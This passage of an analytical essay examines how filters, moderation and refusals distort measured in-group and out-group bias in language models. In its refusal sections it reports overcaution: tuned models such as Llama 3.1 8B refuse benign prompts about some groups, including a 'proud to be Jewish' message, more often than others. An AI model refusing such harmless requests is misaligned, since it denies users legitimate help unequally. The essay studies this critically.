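Hu and colleagues say more sentences survive with the context prompt because the models that can answer it tend to be larger and more advanced, and because the context makes their writing more varied. The first reason can't explain a change within a single model, so the prompt itself matters a great deal.

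Changing the prompt can also widen or narrow the gap. Adding context narrowed the gap between "We" and "They" in four models and widened it by 13 and 16 points in the other two. The feminine gap in Qwen3-8B grew by only 4.6 points, an increase that a change of prompt could easily have produced without tuning.

### What chat training did to Llama 2

Llama 2 comes closer to a modern chatbot, since Meta used preference training to make the chat versions. Unfortunately, Hu and colleagues gave the base versions the bare prompt and the chat versions the context prompt:

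| Size | We: base, bare | We: chat, context | They: base, bare | They: chat, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29.6 | 34.4 | 54.3 | 64.7 |
| 13B | 31.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 71.4 |
| 70B | 30.8 | 28.6 | 54.9 | 57.9 |

Survival was slightly higher in the chat versions of Llama 2 than in the base versions, by an average of 3 points for "We" and 10 for "They", but only the chat versions had the context prompt. In the Dolly models, that prompt alone raised survival by about 30 points for "We" and 25 for "They". If it helps Llama 2 as much, chat training would have lowered survival by roughly 27 points for "We" and 15 for "They", though nobody has tested this by giving both versions the same prompt.

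Preference training may not be necessary for this kind of loss. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by tuning the first LLaMA-7B on answers from text-davinci-003. Even with context, 29.2% of Alpaca's "We" sentences and 58.7% of its "They" sentences survived, close to the 31.5% and 52.3% for LLaMA-7B without context.

### Why chat models repeat themselves

When Hu and colleagues asked chat models to finish the sentence "we are", the models kept repeating a few phrases, even after the researchers raised the temperature to make word choice more random.

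Randomness in word choice makes little difference when a model gives one answer nearly all of the probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a simpler task, asking GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the tries. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

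They also asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities and measured the error as the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is the requested share of answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is its actual share. If the request is for 70% A and 30% B but the model always answers A, the distance is 0.3. Tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B.

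To separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied the amount of tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added different proportions of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. This is good evidence that instruction tuning itself reduces variety, at least when the task is picking from a list.

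With the prompt fixed, the increase was about three quarters as large as the increase between the released Qwen models, so the chat format may account for some of the remaining quarter. *The Price of Format* (2025) investigates this by replacing the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply with meaningless ones, or with plain labels such as "User". Later researchers cite it as evidence that chat formatting reduces variety.

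Tuning could make a model repetitive in several ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes repetition to "typicality bias", meaning that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, so preference training rewards it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also lists this bias among the causes and gives the example of Google's Gemma models, which habitually name fictional characters Elara.

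The example answers used in tuning may be too narrow as well. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. The tuned models' stories varied less. Variety increased with model size among base models but generally decreased with size among tuned ones. In their own training runs, adding more examples reduced variety further. They conclude that a model learns the limited range of subjects in the examples along with the style of answering, and that larger models learn both more thoroughly.

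### Varied words, similar meanings

Loss of variety doesn't necessarily mean that an overlap filter will remove more sentences, because the filter looks only for shared wording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7B version of Olmo 3 through each stage of tuning. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These are the changes as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

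| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The researchers argue that this is why Think lost most of its variety at the first stage. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, kept 93% of its variety.

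On story prompts, Think's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its variety of wording, measured by distinct runs of one to five words, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A tuned model can tell much the same story in different words each time, and an overlap filter would keep the repeated stories. This may explain why four of the tuned Mandarin models had such high survival rates.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found the opposite for wording. Tuned models' stories were also less varied on a measure based on runs of words. The two results may be compatible, because a count of distinct word runs also falls when a single text repeats itself, and base models tend to do this at low temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the Olmo team recommends 1.0 for the base. Some of the rise could therefore come from tuned models repeating themselves less within each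 story, which wouldn't affect a filter that compares sentences with one another.

None of these studies calculates survival under a five-word overlap rule, so they can't predict whether tuning would raise or lower it.

### When the model refuses to write the sentence

Refusal can reduce the number of usable sentences before filtering begins. It mainly affects tuned models. If every request should yield one sentence, then

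usable sentences per request = (1 − refusal rate) × survival rate.

Suppose a model refuses 16% of requests about one group and 5% of requests about another, and a filter keeps 70% of the sentences the model writes about each. For every 1,000 requests per group, this leaves 588 usable sentences about the first group and 665 about the second. If a researcher removes the refusals before filtering, the survival rate is 70% for both groups and doesn't show this difference. If the researcher leaves the refusals in and the filter removes them all, the survival rates are 58.8% and 66.5%, and the difference in refusals looks like a difference in filtering.

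Liu and colleagues' filter would have removed many replies that answered the prompt instead of continuing it. When they gave Qwen-Plus only the words "We are", it replied "Hello!" and asked for the rest of the message. Because they split sentences at exclamation marks, they would have kept only the greeting, which is too short to pass the filter. The context prompt was meant to prevent such replies. For any that remained to explain Qwen-Plus's whole 11.8-point gap, the model would have had to give them to about one in seven feminine requests and to no default ones.

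### Which groups do models refuse to write about?

The group named in a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 requests for insulting or discriminatory text. It tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on these requests, with Gemini's safety filter on and off.

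Among religious groups, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. They refused requests about Mexicans more often than those about Americans, Canadians or the French. All the models except GPT-4o also complied less often with requests about transgender people than with those about men or women. For GPT-4o, gender made no significant difference. Refusing is the right response to these requests, so the groups with low refusal rates get less protection.

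About 72% of all responses were refusals with wording so standard that a keyword search could identify them. An overlap filter would remove nearly all of these refusals for the same reason.

Models also refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available tuned models on several collections of prompts, including ToxiGen's statements about 13 groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of the benign statements that mention Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mention Latino people, compared with 8.61% of all benign statements. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to answer a message from someone "proud to be Jewish" because the response might seem discriminatory.

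Two other language models judged which responses were refusals. They agreed closely, putting Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate at 8.61% and 8.71%.

The researchers warn against comparing raw refusal rates, which mix toxic and benign prompts. Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign prompts and 45% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention:

| Group | Share of prompts that are toxic | Raw refusal rate | Refusal rate if half were toxic |
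|---|---|---|---|
| L | 30% | 17% | 25% |
| M | 60% | 29% | 25% |

The model treats the two groups identically, but the raw rate is 12 points higher for M. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating the refusal rate each group would have if it had the same mix of prompts as the whole collection. They then subtract the corrected rate from the raw one. The difference equals

(the group's toxic share − the overall toxic share) × (refusal rate for toxic prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts),

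with both refusal rates taken from prompts about that group. It therefore measures the effect of the mix, although the table that lists these differences calls positive ones "over-protection". In ToxiGen the mix hardly matters, since none of the listed differences exceeds 1.2 points. For Llama 3.1 8B and Jewish people, the correction raises the refusal rate by about half a point.

The 16.32% figure doesn't need this correction because it covers only benign prompts. But ToxiGen contains different statements about each group, so the benign ones about Jewish people may deal with more sensitive subjects. Swapping the group names within the same statements would show how much of the difference comes from the name.

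Llama 3.1 8B refused more harmless prompts about Jewish people, but this didn't protect them better. The model responded unsafely to 0.19% of the toxic prompts about them, compared with 0.11% of toxic prompts overall. These rates are tiny and depend heavily on the judge. The second judge put the overall rate at 1.12%.

Refusal rates vary more between models than between groups. Qwen2.5 7B refused 3.3% of ToxiGen's benign statements and a 7B DeepSeek model refused 0.9%, while Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 50%. All the prompts were in English, and Al Hasan and Biswas caution that Qwen and DeepSeek models may behave differently in Chinese, so their low rates don't rule out refusals as a cause of the feminine gap in Mandarin.

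## What unequal removal does to measured bias

Refusals and filters leave a researcher with fewer sentences to analyse and can also change what the analysis finds. Both studies that published survival rates by pronoun measured bias only on the sentences that survived. If the filter removed mostly cheerful sentences about one group and mostly hostile ones about another, the remaining text misrepresents what the models wrote, even if the researchers scored every remaining sentence correctly.

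### The bias the two studies found

Hu and colleagues used a classifier to label each surviving sentence positive, neutral or negative. Across 56 models, with 1,000 sentences per pronoun from each, about 48% of "We" sentences were positive, compared with 32% of "They" sentences. About 12% of "We" sentences and 22% of "They" sentences were negative. After adjusting for sentence length and repeated words within a sentence, the odds of being positive were 1.93 times as high for "We" sentences as for "They" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 2.15 times as high for "They" sentences as for "We" sentences. The researchers call the first difference ingroup solidarity and the second outgroup hostility. In human-written web text, the odds ratios were 1.68 and 1.69.

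Many tuned models showed less bias. GPT-4 showed practically none, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.00, and only one of the 28 models tested with a context sentence had a ratio above 2 on either measure. Most base models were given only the bare prompt, so the prompt may explain some of this difference. Where base and tuned models both answered the bare prompt, tuning lowered the odds ratio for hostility by about a quarter and left the ratio for solidarity unchanged.

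Liu and colleagues used Alibaba's sentiment classifier in an early version of their Mandarin study. In all ten models, "We" sentences were more often positive and "They" sentences more often negative. In the base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the feminine form of "They" as for the default form. The tuned models showed no clear difference between the two forms, except for Qwen3-8B, where the ratio was about 1.5.

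The later version adds toxicity scores and uses DeepSeek-V3 to score sentiment, even though DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the ten models tested. According to the abstract of the published version, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026), tuning often reduced differences in sentiment, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. The higher toxicity scores for the feminine "They" also come from this version.

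### How a filter changes an odds ratio

A filter multiplies the number of positive "We" sentences by their survival rate and the number of other "We" sentences by theirs, so it multiplies the odds of a positive sentence by the ratio of those two rates. The same happens to the "They" sentences. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio after = odds ratio before × (*w*₊ / *w*₀) / (*t*₊ / *t*₀),

where *w*₊ and *w*₀ are the survival rates of positive and other "We" sentences, and *t*₊ and *t*₀ are the same rates for "They".

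Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences with each pronoun, of which 400 "We" sentences and 250 "They" sentences are positive. The odds ratio is (400/600) / (250/750), or 2.0. Here are three things a filter might do:

| What the filter removes | We: positive / other | They: positive / other | We survival | They survival | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 / 600 | 250 / 750 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
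| 40% of We and 20% of They, whatever the sentiment | 240 / 360 | 200 / 600 | 60% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 200 positive We sentences | 200 / 600 | 250 / 750 | 80% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 200 positive We and 200 non-positive They sentences | 200 / 600 | 250 / 550 | 80% | 80% | 0.73 |

The measured bias is exactly right with survival rates of 60% and 80%, but points in the wrong direction when both rates are 80%. A survival gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a distorted result. The distortion depends on whether sentiment affects survival, and whether it does so differently for the two pronouns.

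Toxicity scores work a little differently, because they are averages rather than odds. The average after filtering is

average before + (covariance of score and survival) / survival rate,

where the covariance is positive if high-scoring sentences survive more often. Suppose 900 of 1,000 feminine sentences score 0.05 and the other 100 score 0.35, for an average of 0.08. If the filter removes 300 of the bland sentences as repeats, the average rises to 0.093, although the model wrote nothing more toxic.

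Both studies adjusted their sentiment results for sentence length, which helps with the length rule. If a filter removes sentences only for being short, comparing sentences of similar length avoids most of the distortion. Neither this adjustment nor the one for repeated words helps with the overlap rule, which removes sentences that resemble each other. The adjustment for repeated words concerns repetition inside one sentence.

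### Were the repeated sentences cheerful?

Neither study reports survival rates by sentiment. The best clue is Hu and colleagues' list of ten repetitive "We" sentences. A filter that kept the first sentence of each match would drop four of them, none of which is negative. Three say that "we" are ready for any challenge, and the fourth offers to help with questions.

If the removed "We" sentences in the main data were like these, *w*₊ would be lower than *w*₀, and the filter would have made the models look less favourable to "us" than they were. This is only an inference, because the list comes from a prompt the researchers abandoned, and they print no comparable list for "They". If models also repeat cheerful sentences about "them", the two effects could cancel.

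Results from the models that were given both prompts don't support the inference. In five of these models, a larger share of "We" sentences survived the filter when the prompt included a random sentence from the web as context. If the filter had been hiding favouritism by removing cheerful repeats, the odds ratio should have risen as fewer repeats were removed. It rose only in text-bison and fell in the other four, for example from 2.31 to 1.19 in the smallest Dolly model. This is a weak test, however, because the added sentence also changes what a model writes about.

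### The widest possible error

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes a cautious way to handle such data by calculating the lowest and highest results the missing values would allow. These bounds are reliable but can be very wide when much of the data is missing.

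If a share *s* of the sentences survives and a share *p* of the survivors is positive, then the positive share of all the sentences lies between

*s* × *p* and *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*).

The lower bound assumes that no removed sentence was positive, and the upper bound assumes that all of them were. Filtering left 15% of Qwen3-8B's "We" sentences. If 40% of those were positive, the positive share of all its "We" sentences before filtering could be from 6% to 91%.

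Hu and colleagues published enough counts to calculate bounds for their models. The odds ratios below are calculated directly from those counts, without the adjustments for length and repeated words. The bounds assume that the 1,000 scored sentences are typical of all the survivors.

| Model | We: positive after filtering | We: possible share before | They: positive after filtering | They: possible share before | Odds ratio after | Possible odds ratio before |
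|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 36% | 27–51% | 22% | 18–37% | 2.0 | 0.64–4.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 52% | 30–72% | 29% | 19–51% | 2.7 | 0.41–10.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64% | 20–89% | 45% | 25–70% | 2.2 | 0.11–25 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 51% | 4–96% | 34% | 14–73% | 2.0 | 0.02–148 |

All four ranges include 1, so the surviving sentences alone can't prove that any of these models favoured "us" in its unfiltered writing. But the extremes are very unlikely, because an overlap filter doesn't test for sentiment, and to reach them it would have to remove only positive "We" sentences and only non-positive "They" sentences, or the reverse.

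A more useful question is how selective the filter would have to be to create the whole gap between "We" and "They" sentences. For davinci, selective removal of "We" sentences couldn't have created it. Even if none of the removed "We" sentences was positive, 27% of all "We" sentences would have been positive before filtering, still above the 22% for the "They" sentences that stayed. Selective removal of "They" sentences could have created the gap only if about 95% of the removed ones were positive. It is hard to imagine a repetition rule doing that, so davinci almost certainly did write more positively about "us".

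Llama 2 70B lost far more sentences, so much less selection would be enough to explain its measured bias. If 36% of its removed "We" sentences were positive, compared with 64% of the survivors, and the filter removed "They" sentences regardless of sentiment, the original odds ratio would have been 1. The cheerful examples suggest selection in the opposite direction, but nobody can be sure without the removed sentences.

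Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten other ways of classifying sentiment and found broadly the same pattern. This reduces the risk that a faulty classifier produced the result, but it doesn't correct for a selective filter, because changing the classifier doesn't restore the removed sentences.

### Is high survival a good enough defence?

Liu and colleagues defend their results by pointing to the models with high survival, which answers the concern that Qwen3-8B drove the overall pattern. High survival also narrows the bounds on the original odds ratio. When 80% of sentences survive for both pronouns, and 40% of the surviving "We" sentences and 25% of the surviving "They" sentences are positive, that ratio must lie between 0.71 and 4.3.

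The defence is weaker for small effects, because slightly uneven filtering could produce them. One example is the early finding that base models wrote more negatively about the feminine "They". Suppose that 25% of the feminine sentences were negative before filtering, that 70% survived overall, and that the filter removed negative and other default sentences at the same rate. Even with no difference between the groups before filtering, an odds ratio of 1.1 would appear if 75% of the negative feminine sentences survived and 68% of the others did. A ratio of 1.3 would require a much larger gap in survival, 85% against 65%. The filter is therefore fairly unlikely to explain the upper end of the reported range, but it could easily explain the lower end.

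The defence fails for the feminine result in tuned models. In the early version, Qwen3-8B was the only tuned model with a clear difference in negativity between the two forms of "They", and it lost about four fifths of its sentences. The four tuned models with high survival showed no clear difference.

Text from real conversations is a better check. Hu and colleagues collected sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from two large archives of chatbot conversations, and they mention no length or overlap filter for this step. In the chatbots' sentences, the odds ratios were 1.71 and 1.92 for positive "We" sentences and 1.40 and 1.78 for negative "They" sentences. The basic pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on the filter, though users' questions may have shaped what the chatbots wrote.

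Liu and colleagues similarly checked 4,079 Chinese sentences from one of the archives. ChatGPT's sentences had odds ratios of around 2, higher than in the controlled experiment. Only 65 of the sentences used the feminine "They", too few to compare it with the default, and none came from the Chinese models. The evidence for a difference between "We" and "They" is therefore much stronger than for one between the two forms of "They".

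### Moderation filters remove what the test measures

A quality filter that removes repetitive sentences affects measured bias unintentionally when repetition correlates with sentiment. A moderation filter affects it by design because it blocks hateful sentences, so a count of hateful sentences in a moderated product's output depends on both the model and the filter.

The survival rate of hateful sentences is the filter's false negative rate, and that of acceptable sentences is one minus its false positive rate. For each group, moderation therefore multiplies the odds that a sentence is hateful by

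false negative rate / (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose a model writes 60 hateful sentences in every 1,000 about group N and 120 in every 1,000 about group O, which gives an odds ratio of 2.1. The table shows the effect of two filters that never flag acceptable sentences:

| Filter | Hateful sentences left, N | Hateful sentences left, O | Odds ratio, O to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 | 2.1 |
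| Misses 10% for both groups | 6 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Misses 50% for N and 5% for O | 30 | 6 | 0.21 |

The even-handed filter removes nine tenths of the hateful sentences but leaves the odds ratio unchanged, so a study that reports only the ratio would not show the improvement. With the uneven filter, the model seems biased against N, although it wrote twice as many hateful sentences about O.

Which result is correct depends on the purpose of the test. People who use the product read only what the filter leaves, so a regulator interested in their experience should test the model and filter together. A researcher who wants to know what the model learned needs its unfiltered output, which a company may not provide. Any moderation in the online services that Liu and colleagues used would already have affected the text they scored.

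Moderation should distort toxicity scores more than sentiment scores, because moderation filters target toxic text, and a sentence can be negative without being toxic. For example, an apology for a late delivery is negative, but a moderation filter is unlikely to block it.

Filtering a model's training data has a different effect, because it changes what the model writes. Hu and colleagues trained several models further on tweets by supporters of the two main American parties. The odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for positive "We" sentences and from 1.83 to 6.50 for negative "They" sentences. They then repeated the training on a small GPT-2 model after deleting positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the tweets. Deleting half of either kind made little difference, but deleting all of both brought the biases down to about the level of the original model or lower.

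### Exclusions in a test of gender bias

Other bias tests also discard output, sometimes from whole experimental conditions. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied whether language models choose different pronouns when a prompt resembles a test of gender bias. They described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair, and recorded whether six models continued with "he", "she" or "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they gave an instruction or just a sentence to continue. Prompts that looked more like a test produced more "they" and less "he".

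The models often answered with something other than a pronoun. When more than 60% of a model's answers to one version of a task had no pronoun, Gao and Kreiss excluded that version from their analysis of the models' written choices. This removed two to five of the 11 versions for each model.

The exclusions removed 14 of the 18 combinations of model and version that had no instruction, but only four of the 48 that had one. The four remaining combinations without an instruction all came from a single task, and a word-association task dropped out of the comparison of measures entirely. Gao and Kreiss think enough prompts without an instruction remained for an overall analysis, but that seems optimistic for the written choices. The exclusions fell mainly on the prompts that least resembled a test, which were the most needed for comparison.

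The 60% limit also keeps versions with a lot of missing output. In two of them, 58% of one model's answers had no pronoun. Some of the models' answers avoided pronouns by writing "this person" or "the individual", which is arguably the least gendered choice. Suppose 58 of 100 answers do this, 30 use "he" and 12 use "she". Then 71% of the answers with pronouns are masculine, but only 30% of all answers are.

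Gao and Kreiss largely avoid the problem in their main results, which use the probability that a model assigns to each pronoun. They can read these probabilities even when the model writes something else, so they don't have to exclude anything. This method doesn't work with models whose developers hide the probabilities.

### Putting refusals back doesn't fix the measurement

Researchers often delete refusals before scoring a model's answers for bias. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested how including refusals changes the results. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of questions, they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. In another, they asked what should be done in situations such as a request for housing assistance.

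Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. On the first set, it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the second set, it refused 58 and 33, respectively. The researchers caution that the model may have been reacting to international sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself.

They then scored the answers with seven tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so the tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated refusals as unbiased. Putting the refusals back therefore made the model's treatment of North Koreans look better. One judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were left out, but 2.03 times as often when they were included.

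The three models gave 180 responses about each nationality, of which 137 about North Koreans and 160 about Americans were not refusals. Including the refusals and counting them all as unbiased multiplies the ratio by 137/160, or 0.86, which explains the size of the fall. Counted this way, a model appears less biased against a group when it refuses to discuss that group more often.

One word list appeared to detect the problem only because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list of hurtful words. The list's ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18, but was 0.77 without that entry.

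Kashif and colleagues conclude that no tool that scores one response at a time can detect unequal refusal, however accurate it is, because the inequality appears only when groups are compared. The remedy is to count refusals separately.

### What should a study report?

Unlike the answer to a skipped survey question, a removed sentence is still available to the researcher, who can score it instead of relying on worst-case bounds. For each pronoun or group, a study should report how many positive, neutral and negative sentences the model wrote and how many of each survived filtering. Readers could then calculate how much the filter changed the odds ratio. Studies that use toxicity scores can publish separate averages for the kept and removed sentences.

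The unfiltered result isn't necessarily the better one. If a model writes "We are ready to tackle any challenge" 300 times, the unfiltered count includes 300 positive sentences and reflects how often a user would see them. The filtered count includes the sentence about once and better reflects the range of things the model writes. A bias that appears in only one of the two counts is still a finding, but it supports a narrower claim.

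Separate counts for the length and overlap rules would help here too. The overlap rule removes repeated sentences, which have a sentiment worth recording, while the length rule removes replies such as "Hello!", which aren't about "us".

Studies should report each group's refusal rate next to its bias scores. Khorramrouz and Levy also count partial refusals separately, and results from Kashif and colleagues suggest that this is useful. On the first set of questions, the models opened 28 of 160 answers about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 answers about North Koreans. Refusals were more common for North Koreans, so combining them with the disclaimers would have hidden part of both differences.

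Studies that exclude whole conditions should list them, as Gao and Kreiss do, and show whether a stricter or looser limit changes the result.

Finally, researchers should publish the filter's code, because small details can change the result. Kashif and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Their first version recognised only the straight apostrophe, and Llama had written 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with a curly one. On the second set of questions, that version would have put the refusal rate for North Koreans at 1.15 times the rate for Americans, rather than the corrected 1.76 times.
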